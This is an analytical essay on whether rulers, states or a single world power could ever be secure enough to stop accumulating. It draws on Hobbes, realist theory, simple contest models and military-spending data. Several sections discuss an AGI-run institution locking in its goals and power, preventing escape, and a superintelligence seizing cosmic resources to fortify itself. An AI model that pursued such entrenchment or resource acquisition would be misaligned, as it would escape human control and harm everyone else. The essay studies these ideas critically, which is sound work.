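# Can a ruler or state ever be secure enough to stop accumulating? Singletons, verified pacts and defense-dominant technology

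## What would it mean to have enough security?

Rulers and states use part of what they have to protect the rest. They pay soldiers, build walls and missiles, watch their neighbors, and sometimes take new territory to shield what they already hold. A *controller* is whoever holds decisive power over some domain, whether a ruler, a state, a coalition or, in some writing about the far future, a machine. Its *security demand* is the amount of resources it wants to spend on keeping what it has. Political theorists have argued since the seventeenth century over whether security demand has a natural limit. If it does, a controller can reach a *security ceiling*, a level of protection beyond which it no longer thinks more is worth the resources, and can use what remains for other things. Without a limit, every gain is one more thing to guard, and the controller keeps accumulating wealth, arms and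 land for as long as anyone else has any.

Three arrangements might give a ruler or state enough security to stop accumulating. One is a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. Another is a *verified pact*, in which rivals agree to limit their arms or power and each can check that the others comply. The third is *defense-dominant* technology, which makes protecting something much cheaper than taking it. Whether any of these could work depends on why rulers and states want more than they have, and on how much safety each further unit of spending buys.

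### Hobbes and the man of moderate wants

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributes to people in general an unending "desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death." He explains this desire mainly by insecurity rather than greed. Some people do hope for more intense pleasures, but even a person who would be content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well unless he acquires more. Hobbes's example is kings, who have the greatest power of all and still work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

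In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Anyone who plants, builds or owns good land must therefore expect others to combine and take it, and the new owners then face the same threat. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as one can, by force or trickery, until one can "see no other power great enough to endanger him."

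That clause describes a security ceiling. Hobbes thinks that safety requires a finite amount of power, but that the amount depends on how much everyone else has, and among near equals who can form alliances, few people will ever reach it. He also argues that moderate people cannot stop because some men enjoy conquest and pursue it "farther than their security requires." Their neighbors would gladly stay within modest bounds, but they could not survive for long by only defending themselves, so they must expand too. This argument assumes that pure defense eventually fails, and a good deal of later scholarship concerns when that is true.

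Hobbes doubted that individuals had ever lived in a state of war all over the world at once, but he saw sovereigns as permanently in the posture of gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors. He thought this standoff much more bearable than a war among individuals, because kings protect their subjects' industry while confronting one another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, adds that states are harder to kill than people. He repeats Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England, that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A state that can survive an attack can wait to see whether a threat is real.

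### The security dilemma

Hobbes's argument relied partly on men who love conquest. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz showed how the same result could arise without them. When groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each worries that another will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so each acquires power to escape the power of the rest. Its new power makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group in such a world can ever feel entirely safe, the competition continues. Herz called this the *security dilemma*.

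Waltz (1988) argues in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that a state of war will exist whether every state lusts for power or every state wants only its own safety. A government that arms for defense looks threatening to its neighbor. When the neighbor arms in response, the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

People can usually protect their homes without threatening others. As Jervis observes, a person who puts bars on the windows or moves to a safer street alarms only burglars. But the fleet Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open was large enough to raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a strong navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin.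 Jervis calls this half correct, because the German navy was aimed at Britain, but German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

States can fall into a spiral of territorial expansion even when they face no rival great power. They seek buffer zones, then need further zones to protect those. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard in order to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways were "getting further and further away from India." Jervis treats this as a separate problem from the security dilemma, while Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), counts it as part of the dilemma. Either way, this is the mechanism closest to Hobbes's original worry, because the acquisitions themselves create the need for more.

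Glaser stresses that the severity of the security dilemma varies even though the absence of a world government is constant. Its severity depends chiefly on how attack compares with defense and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain had the sea around it and a stable government, so it could let minor wars and revolutions on the Continent pass. Austria had strong powers on its borders and subjects whom foreign revolutions might inspire, and its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. Jervis argues that both countries wanted to preserve what they had, but Austria had to threaten others to do so and Britain did not. The British case is hard to reconcile with a general claim that states can never feel safe enough.

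### How much power is enough

Realist scholars explain international politics by the efforts of states to survive without any authority above them. They disagree about how far this shared premise, the motive to survive, drives states.

Waltz, the central figure among the *defensive realists*, treats power as a means that can harm a state that has too much of it. Too little invites attack, and too much leads other states to build up their arms and unite against the strongest. Sensible leaders therefore want an appropriate amount. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, Waltz's main opponent on this point, writes that Waltz's states aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, which gives them the best chance of survival but doesn't guarantee it. According to *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's work in The National Interest, defensive realists expect states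 to stop well short of dominance where geography, technology or social organization favors the defender. In principle, all states could then be safe at once.

Mearsheimer's own position is *offensive realism*, set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) lists its five assumptions: no government stands above states; all great powers have some capacity to attack; none can be certain of another's intentions; survival is their primary goal; and states act rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that the best way to survive is to be the most powerful state in the system. In this account, a great power stops seeking more power only when it dominates the globe, which no state has ever done, as Sempa (2002) notes in a review. Because oceans make global conquest so hard, great powers in practice settle for dominating their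 own region and preventing any other state from dominating another.

According to Gowan's *A Calculus of Power*, Mearsheimer thinks states don't stop at a comfortable lead because they can't tell what margin over their neighbors is safe today, or predict what those neighbors will be capable of in ten or twenty years. The second unknown seems harder to dismiss. Jervis argues that intentions can change too, since leaders who are sincerely satisfied with what they have cannot bind their successors to feel the same.

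Uncertainty alone does not support Mearsheimer's conclusion. Firms and workers act under uncertainty all the time without preparing for the worst case, as Slenzok points out, and Canadians know well enough, if not with certainty, that the United States will not overrun them soon. Glaser also thinks it is a mistake for states to assume the worst, because doing so supports needlessly provocative policies. Slenzok finds the missing premise in Glenn Snyder's 2002 observation that Mearsheimer's great powers value security much more than Waltz's do. Slenzok goes further and argues that Mearsheimer's conclusion requires them to value it absolutely. Ordinarily each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before, so a state already as secure as, say, Turkey may well prefer schools or consumption to a bid for regional dominance. Slenzok writes as a free-market critic of the state and distrusts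 all theories that treat governments as guardians of a national interest, but this argument does not depend on that distrust.

The historical evidence partly supports both sides. Of the five bids for regional dominance that Mearsheimer himself discusses, Slenzok counts four disasters (Napoleonic France, Germany twice, and imperial Japan) and one success, the United States, whose neighbors were exceptionally weak. Five cases are few, and we cannot know whether a less ambitious Germany would have been safer. Even so, it would be odd for a state that cares above all about survival to pursue a policy that usually ends in ruin. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), Mearsheimer still calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system of industrialized states. A summary under the same title in India's World quotes his view that the search for security "never goes away" and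 reports his count of nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945. These wars show that rivalry persisted as the number of great powers changed, but not that each of them wanted all the power it could get.

Rendall suggests an explanation of the same record that needs neither theory of motives. States can easily survive without being great powers, as Norway, Niger and North Korea do, but remaining a great power is hard, and competition for that rank often favors risk-takers. The states at the top at any given time would then be more aggressive than their safety requires, because less aggressive states seldom get there.

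### Accumulation that a ceiling would not stop

If Rendall is right, some of what looks like demand for security is demand for something else. Hobbes wrote that men quarrel for gain, safety and reputation, and only safety has a point at which they have enough. In his account, even kings who have secured their power at home and abroad develop new desires. Some want fame from new conquests, some want ease and pleasure, and others want to be admired for their skill in an art. A security ceiling would free resources for all these kings, but those who want conquest would still threaten their neighbors.

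Glaser uses the word "greedy" for states that would expand even if they were safe, because the usual labels, "expansionist" and "aggressive," don't distinguish expanding for security from expanding for other reasons. The same state may have both motives. Moral aims count as greedy in this classification, since safety does not satisfy them either. Mearsheimer's account of 1992 to 2016 gives an example. The United States was then the only great power, and he describes it as pursuing "liberal hegemony" by setting out to spread liberal democracy, open the world economy and build international institutions. By his own theory, a state without a peer had unusually little to fear, yet the United States enlarged its commitments.

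Private interests inside a state work in a similar way, since the profit from war and weapons would remain however safe the state became. Slenzok notes that leaders seldom pay for wars out of their own pockets, and Jervis mentions pressure from arms industries as a reason a government may value weapons for their own sake.

The motives also affect one another. A state that wants only safety would be content inside its borders if its neighbors were content too, but it has reason to seize a buffer if one of them is greedy. This is Glaser's modern version of Hobbes's point about men who enjoy conquest. A few controllers with unlimited aims can make all the others seek more security, so an arrangement meant to satisfy the desire for safety also has to contain those few.

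### A model of spending on safety

Suppose now that a controller wants only to keep what it has. A small model shows what "enough" could mean for it. The controller has holdings worth V. It spends x on safety and loses everything with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. It chooses x to minimize its expected loss plus its spending:

p(x)·V + x

It keeps spending as long as one more unit reduces the expected loss by more than one unit. The level at which it stops is its security ceiling for holdings of that size, and that ceiling depends on the shape of p(x).

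**Exponential returns.** Let p = p₀·exp(−kx). Here p₀ is the risk with no protection at all, and k measures how quickly spending buys safety. Each unit of spending cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, as successive independent locks on a door might. One more unit reduces the expected loss by k·p₀·V·exp(−kx). Setting this equal to 1 gives

x = ln(k·p₀·V)/k

If k·p₀·V is below 1, protection is not worth buying and the controller spends nothing. With k = 1 and p₀ = 0.1, a controller with V = 1,000 spends about 4.6, and one with V = 1,000,000 spends about 11.5.

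**Slow returns.** Let p = p₀/(1 + x). Spending still helps, but pushing the risk down gets steadily harder. One more unit saves p₀·V/(1 + x)², and setting that equal to 1 gives

x = √(p₀·V) − 1

The same two controllers now spend 9 and about 315.

**A contest.** So far the danger has been a fixed feature of the world, like a flood. A rival adjusts. Economists describe this with a *contest*, a model in which each side's chance of winning depends on its own spending relative to its rival's. If the rival spends y, the controller's chance of losing is

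p = yᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. At m = 1 a side that outspends its rival two to one wins two times in three, and at m = 2 it wins four times in five. Let both sides have V at stake. One more unit of spending reduces a side's expected loss by m·V·xᵐ⁻¹·yᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ)². The two sides are alike, so in equilibrium x = y, and the expression shrinks to mV/(4x). Setting it equal to 1 gives

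x = mV/4

With m = 1 each side spends 250 when V is 1,000, and 250,000 when V is 1,000,000. Each ends with an even chance of losing everything, the same odds as if both had spent one unit. (The formula holds up to m = 2. Above that, a side would do better to give up than to pay more than half of V for a coin toss.)

| How spending affects risk | Amount at V = 1,000 | Share | Amount at V = 1,000,000 | Share |
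|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential returns | 4.6 | 0.46% | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| Slow returns | 9 | 0.9% | 315 | 0.03% |
| Symmetric contest, m = 1 | 250 | 25% | 250,000 | 25% |

The table separates three things that "enough security" can mean. A controller's demand for security may stay fixed as its wealth grows, grow more slowly than its wealth, or remain a constant share of it. Demand is strictly fixed only if protection beyond some level has no further effect, but exponential returns come close, since a thousandfold increase in holdings adds only about seven units. With slow returns, demand keeps growing, and a sufficiently rich controller will hardly notice, although anyone else who could have used those resources might. In the contest, demand remains a constant share of wealth, so a state that doubles its wealth also doubles its arms if its rival's wealth doubles too.

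The contest figures are high partly because they assume that a fight is certain. If the chance of a fight is only one in ten, each side spends a tenth as much, or 2.5 percent of V, which is still a constant share. Actual military spending does not clearly match any one row of the table. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, note that it has fallen considerably as a share of world output since the Cold War but remains above 2 percent. The share could have fallen because economies outgrew a roughly fixed need, or because the great powers thought a fight less likely, and the total alone doesn't show which.

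The security dilemma appears in the contest as a series of replies. At m = 1, a side's best reply to a rival who spends y is to spend √(V·y) − y. If V = 1,000 and one side starts with a single unit of arms, the other's best reply is about 31. The best reply to that is 144, followed by 236 and then 250, where neither side gains by changing its spending. Neither side wants the other's property at any step. If the winner also takes the loser's holdings, each side has twice as much at stake and spends 500 instead of 250.

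In the model of Garfinkel and Syropoulos, two countries first arm and then either fight over a resource or divide it peacefully. Total arming under a peaceful division tends to be higher when the countries are closer in size, because a small country has too little to arm with, which lets its larger neighbor arm less. The model also shows how the expense of staying safe can become a reason to attack. A peaceful division has to be renegotiated later under the threat of war, so both sides may have to keep arming, while a victor can stop. Countries that care more about the future therefore find war more tempting. Heavy destruction in war makes peace more stable, and if both countries gain enough from trade, they may even be at peace without arming. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modeled two states that must divide their resources indefinitely between arms and the things they value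 for their own sake, and found conditions under which neither ever attacks. That kind of peace can last while both sides keep spending on arms. The continuing expense of keeping an arrangement in force is its *guarding cost*, and it too can be an amount or a share.

All this assumes a controller that weighs safety against other goods. Jervis points out that governments often disagree about the facts, and that even when they agree, they can differ in how much they will give up for a little more security. American opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got there first. In the model, the two camps had different estimates of p and quite possibly different values of V.

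Where returns are exponential, a higher V raises spending only slightly. With k = 1, valuing survival a million times more highly adds only about 14 units. In a contest with m = 1, by contrast, two rivals who each value their position at four times everything they could spend will spend all of it. An actor who ranks survival above everything else, so that no quantity of other goods can compensate for any added risk, has no ceiling in any row of the table, because p(x) never reaches zero and one more unit always reduces the risk a little. Such an actor would stop only if some arrangement brought the risk to exactly zero, or if, as in Waltz's account, power beyond some point made its owner less safe.

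A controller can reach its ceiling and still be unsafe. With exponential returns, the controller that owns 1,000 stops spending when its risk has fallen to one in a thousand. If it runs that risk every year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37 percent.

### Which term each arrangement changes

A singleton has no rival, so y is zero and the contest disappears, along with the constant share. The singleton still faces dangers that do not come from a peer, including the secret plots that Hobbes thought could bring down the strongest. How much it would want to spend then depends on whether its returns against those dangers resemble the exponential row of the table or the slow one.

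A verified pact leaves the rival in place and limits what it spends. Suppose two sides with V = 1,000 agree to stop at 10 each. Their odds are the same as at 250 each, and both save 240. But the reply formula gives 90 as the most profitable level of arms against a rival that keeps to 10, which cuts one's own chance of losing from one in two to one in ten. Each side knows the other has this incentive to cheat, so the saving depends on each seeing what the other is building in time to respond.

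Cheaper defense means that each unit of spending buys more safety. In the exponential case, raising k from 1 to 10 lowers the spending of a controller with V = 1,000 from 4.6 to 0.7. If k starts very low, raising it can increase spending, because protection that was not worth buying becomes worth buying. Better defense reduces spending by a smaller proportion against a rival that adjusts. Suppose one side only attacks and the other only defends, with V at stake for both and m = 1, and each unit spent on defense counts for nine units of attack. The defender then keeps its holdings nine times out of ten, and each side's spending falls from 25 percent of V to 9 percent, whether V is a thousand or a million.

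## Would a single world power have any reason to keep accumulating?

A singleton has no rival whose arms it must match, so it avoids what would otherwise be its largest defense expense. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists two of its powers: it can "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy", and it can exert "effective control over major features of its domain", such as taxes and the allocation of territory. Maintaining the first power may take a lot of resources, and the definition sets no limit on how much, even though it seems to make a singleton secure by definition. A world government that let its defenses decay would at some point lose that power and stop being a singleton.

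The concept is much broader than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten or thwart. A singleton need not even have a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the values and the people who hold them as one agency. A moral code could have the same effect if it required its followers to favor one another. Once enough people followed such a code and could detect those who didn't, holdouts would do better by joining, and the code could spread to everyone. The members of such a singleton would guard it by watching one another, and that effort would not appear in any budget.

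Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could prevent arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and a race to colonize space in which competitors use up the resources they are racing for. A singleton created early enough could stop one state or individual from using a technological lead to take most of the world's wealth. It could also intervene if competition were pushing the evolution of intelligent life toward a terrible outcome.

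The main argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, so does the whole civilization. When an ordinary state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run neighbors may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures. Bostrom also mentions extra bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force. The outside pressures that protect the subjects of a bad state are threats to its ruler. A singleton is safer than any state in history partly because it doesn't face them, and this is just as true if the singleton is a tyranny. Bostrom still thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form some kind of singleton.

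### Colonists and aliens

By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Several singletons can exist in the universe only if they are too far apart to affect one another.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human) could keep its goals and power for millions of years or longer. Such an institution may have to prevent unauthorized space travel, because people who left its territory could build a civilization that eventually threatened it. They think this danger would probably disappear if the institution had already sent out its own colonists and controlled every resource anyone could reach.

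A world power can thus ban anyone from leaving home or settle everywhere else first. A ban looks easy to enforce, since a rocket launch is hard to hide, but it has to hold for as long as the singleton does, and one successful escape may be enough to defeat it. Settling everywhere first removes the need for a ban, but it requires occupying every place where a rival might one day settle. The singleton would then be accumulating for security even though it had no rival. Balfour's complaint about the ever more distant gateways of India would apply here too, although expanding into an empty galaxy would not provoke anyone.

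Expansion could create the rivals it is meant to prevent if distant colonies developed aims of their own. Finnveden and colleagues think this is avoidable. If each expedition carried a perfect copy of the original values, its descendants could keep them for as long as they lasted, and rules fixed in advance could settle any differences when two branches met. This argument depends on AI systems that keep the same goals indefinitely, and they say they are less certain of that than of the institution's ability to withstand outside threats.

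Aliens are a harder problem because a ban on departures does not apply to them, and at first contact they might already be at least as powerful as the institution. Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable order. They cite modeling that suggests the first sighting of another civilization is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favorable to aliens. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies beyond reach, and an institution that controlled its whole neighborhood by then would never meet an outsider again.

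In the meantime, a ruler who takes aliens seriously cannot know how much strength is enough, unlike Mearsheimer's great powers, which know who their neighbors are and can guess at their growth. The benefit of extra strength depends on how attack compares with defense over such distances. The long delay suggests that a singleton could wait a long time before building up its strength, though it would lose some resources by waiting, because the expansion of space steadily carries distant galaxies out of reach.

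### Dangers without an enemy

Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that already has uncontested economic and military dominance and wants to keep it. Their best guess is that it could do so until usable resources ran out, unless alien civilizations intervened. It would store copies of everything it needed in many places, so that only a worldwide event could endanger it.

Such events are rare. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The main risks are asteroid and comet impacts, enormous volcanic eruptions, and natural pandemics. Impacts and eruptions become global disasters mostly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for several years, which kills plants and the animals that depend on them. An AI civilization could keep going on nuclear power or stored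 energy, and germs would not affect it. A large enough asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but the one that killed the dinosaurs, the biggest to strike in the past hundred million years, did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. Better detection and deflection would reduce the danger further.

Much of this reassurance applies only to machines. The human citizens of a world republic would still need harvests and still catch diseases. If the risk Ord estimates stayed constant, the republic would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters. To have the same chance over a billion years, it would have to cut the risk a thousandfold.

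The spending needed for that depends on which row of the earlier spending table applies. With exponential returns and k = 1, a thousandfold cut takes about seven more units of spending, however low the risk already is. With slow returns, it takes roughly a thousand times the current spending. Independent backups give exponential returns. If each site has a one in ten chance of being destroyed in a given period, the chance of losing them all is one in a million with six sites and one in a trillion with twelve. These figures hold only if the sites fail independently. If the main remaining danger would destroy every site on Earth, a thirteenth site on Earth adds almost no protection, and the next useful site is on another planet. Backups therefore give a singleton a reason to spread, but only to a modest number of places.

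To outlast life on Earth, a single world power would need the means to settle other solar systems, though only a few, near enough to exchange messages within a few years. Finnveden and colleagues cite predictions that all complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years and that the sun will consume the planet in seven to eight billion. They are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up economic growth and technological progress altogether. But if it stopped too early, it would be unable to leave and would eventually perish.

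The second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy eventually runs out everywhere, and no amount of protection can prevent this. A single world power could postpone the end by using less or by collecting more. If it wanted to last as long as physically possible, it would have a reason to gather matter and energy even with no enemies or accidents to fear. It would be stockpiling supplies rather than building defenses, and the only natural limit would be the amount within reach.

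There may also be dangers nobody has thought of. Finnveden and colleagues are not very confident about the next trillion years, noting that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred of its roughly 13 billion years. They mention a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space would tear everything apart, but note that standard cosmology does not predict one. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But a planner cannot estimate what spending against an unknown danger will achieve. General precautions, such as reserves, distance between settlements and more research, all seem to help a little, and it is hard to say when a cautious ruler would have enough of them.

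### Cheap resources and tiny risks

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead to unlimited accumulation. Suppose that a machine with no rivals has the goal of making at least a million paperclips. Even after making them, it would have reason to continue, because a sensible reasoner never gives exactly zero probability to having miscounted or having false memories. It can always count again, inspect the paperclips again, or build more computers to search for ways it might have failed that it overlooked. Each step raises the probability of success by a minute amount, and a machine with no other goal has no reason not to take it.

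The argument applies directly to security. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from the rest of the universe to fortify that region. A single self-reproducing probe could start the collection, after which gathering more resources would take very little effort. Bostrom therefore thinks the fortification might continue indefinitely, even with steeply diminishing returns.

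*Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that such predictions project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. That is true, but Bostrom's machine takes resources because they help a little with its goal of making paperclips, not because it has an urge to dominate.

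The spending model shows what the argument needs. So far, a unit of resources spent on safety has always cost the controller one unit of something else it valued. Let the value of a unit in its best other use be c instead, so that the controller minimizes p(x)·V + c·x. With exponential returns it now stops at

x = ln(k·p₀·V/c)/k

and with slow returns at

x = √(p₀·V/c) − 1

For a controller with holdings of 1,000, a starting risk of 0.1 and k = 1, the security ceiling rises as other uses lose their value:

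| Value of a unit in its best other use (c) | Ceiling, exponential returns | Ceiling, slow returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 11.5 | 315 |
| 0.000000001 | 25.3 | about 316,000 |
| 0 | none | none |

Bostrom's conclusion strictly follows only in the last row, where resources have no competing use. In the row above it, the result depends heavily on the returns. When other uses become a billion times less valuable, a controller with exponential returns devotes five or six times as much to fortification, and one with slow returns devotes about 35,000 times as much. The claim that fortification continues "even under steeply diminishing returns" is therefore correct when resources have no other use, but it is quite misleading when their other uses still have a little value.

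A world democracy would seldom be in the last row, since its billions of people would have other uses for a galaxy. Nor would a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible, because anything it used for defenses could not be made into paperclips. That machine would also accumulate without end, but for paperclips rather than for safety. The argument best fits a controller with narrow and easily satisfied wants, which is odd, because Hobbes's man of moderate wants would have stopped accumulating if his neighbors had let him.

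The argument also assumes that a tiny reduction in risk is worth something, and that more resources never make the controller less safe. The second assumption may be wrong if colonies might break away. If each new settlement increases the risk of rebellion by slightly more than it reduces other risks, the controller has a reason to stop expanding even when resources are free. Waltz's warning about having too much power would then apply to a singleton too, except that the threat would come from its own outposts instead of hostile alliances.

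One kind of reply is to limit what the controller cares about. *Superintelligence 12* mentions risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill, which should make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. Risk aversion seems a poor remedy, because a cautious controller that already rules may want more protection. A short horizon would work, because a ruler who cares only about the next fifty years has no use for a fortress that takes a thousand years to build. But such a ruler would also neglect slow dangers, and might let a colony leave that could become a rival in a century. Merely discounting the future is not enough because, as Bostrom notes, a steady discount reduces the present value of resources obtained a hundred million years from now and the present burden of obtaining them by the same factor.

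A controller could also ignore any risk below some threshold. If it ignores everything under one in a trillion, then with exponential returns it stops accumulating after about 25 units, even if resources are free. But small risks add up. A controller that ignores every danger with a yearly chance below one in a million could be ignoring a thousand of them, and even one danger just under that threshold has about a 63 percent chance of striking within a million years. To avoid this, the threshold has to apply to the combined risk from all dangers over the whole period that matters, and the required protection then grows with the length of that period.

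*Satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term, means accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Bostrom considers two ways of building it into a machine. The first is a goal of making between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, which fails as before because the machine can never be certain that it has hit the range. The second is to have the machine accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. Bostrom argues that this doesn't guarantee a modest plan. The first plan the machine generates might be to maximize the probability of success, which would clear 95 percent, and the machine would then have no reason to look further.

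This reply shows that satisficing does not ensure restraint, but not that restraint is unlikely. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) leaves this open, because it is hard to judge how seriously to take outlandish possibilities when the agent is far more capable than any human. An obvious fix is to have the controller choose the plan that meets the threshold while sacrificing the least value. That rules out converting the solar system into calculators, provided that the controller values the solar system for other uses. But if resources have value in other uses, even an ordinary maximizer has a limit on how much it will accumulate.

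How much security is enough depends on the period considered. A world power with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year has slightly less than even odds of lasting fourteen years. To have a 95 percent chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to be almost perfectly secure each year. Satisficing can limit a world power's demand for security, but the limit may be high if the power has a long horizon.

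### Do safer states spend less?

No singleton has ever existed, so the nearest evidence comes from states that became safer. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, studied 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. They used a model of conflict between pairs of countries to estimate how likely each country was to enter a fatal military dispute with another state. They then tested how well this probability explained military spending, controlling for arms races, friendly countries' defense budgets, actual fighting, civil war, democracy and the size of the economy. Because they calculated the threat in advance, a country did not count as threatened merely because it had ended up in a war.

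A rise of one percentage point in the probability of a fatal dispute was associated with a 3 percent rise in military spending, for example from 2 to 2.06 percent of GDP. States appear to buy less protection when they need less, which is hard to reconcile with an unlimited demand for security.

At that rate, however, a country whose probability of a fatal dispute fell from 10 percent to zero would cut its military budget by only about a quarter. In the contest model, where spending is proportional to the chance of a fight, the budget would fall to zero. Extending the estimate to zero risk is rough, since even the safest countries in the data lived among states that might become dangerous later. Some of the remaining three-quarters is probably insurance against that, and some may have nothing to do with foreign threats.

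Domestic politics seems to affect how closely military spending follows foreign threats. Von Hagen Jamar (2017) finds that in the long nineteenth century, democracies invested in their militaries in proportion to the foreign threat they faced, while autocracies responded less. Von Hagen Jamar argues that leaders who answer to a broad public have more reason to provide public goods such as national security, and that armies serve different purposes under leaders who don't. If the pattern held for a singleton, a world democracy would be more likely than a world autocracy to shrink its forces once the last rival was gone.

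The closest test with a single country is the United States after the Cold War. It spent about 6 percent of its GDP on its military in the mid-1980s and about 3 percent in 2000, nine years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Economic growth explains part of the decline, but inflation-adjusted spending also fell by roughly 30 percent. Losing its only peer evidently made the country want less protection, or at least made its voters less willing to pay for it.

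However, US military spending did not keep falling toward zero. It rose again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and by 2010, with wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, it was close to 5 percent of GDP, even though no peer had appeared. The attack by nineteen hijackers was much like the secret plots Hobbes feared, and the response cost far more than any comparable group could ever have spent. It is debatable how much of that response was driven by a demand for security. Critics of the Iraq war would attribute much of it to other motives, and it took place during the period when, according to Mearsheimer, the United States pursued liberal hegemony.

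A simple account of threat and response fits the years since then no better. China and Russia became more formidable, yet the share of the American economy spent on the military drifted back down. Voronoi's *World Defense Spending by Country* (2026) puts American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, 7.5 percent less than the year before and again about 3 percent of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. China spent an estimated $336 billion and Russia $190 billion. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard 2026), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that military spending in the rest of the world grew by 9.2 percent in 2025.

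Even at the height of its lead, the United States had neither of the powers in Bostrom's definition. It couldn't prevent China's rise, and it did not tax other countries or draw their borders. Part of its military budget was a hedge against future rivals, which a singleton could by definition stop from forming, and part protected allies that are independent powers. Höller (2026), in *Allies surpassed the US in military budget purchasing power last year*, reports that in 2025 those allies' combined military budgets could buy more than the American one. The 3 percent that the United States kept spending in 2000 may therefore be well above what a singleton would need.

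It could also be too low, because military budgets mostly leave out police, prisons, disease control and the search for asteroids. The United States could treat these as separate matters because its armed forces were directed at foreign threats. A singleton would have no foreign armies to face, so nearly everything it spent on safety would go to dangers at home or in nature.

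## Can a world power trust its own guards?

If a singleton spent mainly on dangers at home, much of that spending would go to armed people who could turn on it. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites Milan Svolik's finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Among leadership changes of every kind between 1919 and 2004, the 260 coups make up nearly 9 percent. Defeating every foreign rival would not remove this danger and might make it worse.

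### When a general stays loyal

McMahon and Slantchev reduce the problem to a ruler, a general and an enemy. The enemy can be a foreign state or a rebel movement at home, so a singleton could have one too. The ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. The general's strength, s, is his resources multiplied by his competence. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup against the ruler's defenses, such as a palace guard, which have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). Whoever holds power afterward still has to face the enemy, whose strength is T. A general who is still in place beats the enemy with probability s/(s + T).

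Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. Serving the ruler is worth b, which is higher if the general comes from a group that does well under the regime. A coup attempt costs him c. He stays loyal if

b·s/(s + T) ≥ [s/(s + 1)]·[s/(s + T)] − c

The left side is what he expects from serving, and the right side is what he expects from a coup. A stronger enemy reduces the value of both, since he may not live to enjoy either, but the cost of the coup stays the same. Rearranging gives the weakest enemy that keeps him loyal:

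T = (s/c)·[s/(s + 1) − (b + c)]

A country's enemies can outlast a coup. Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012 and still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight. Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and its conflict with Israel continued through all of them.

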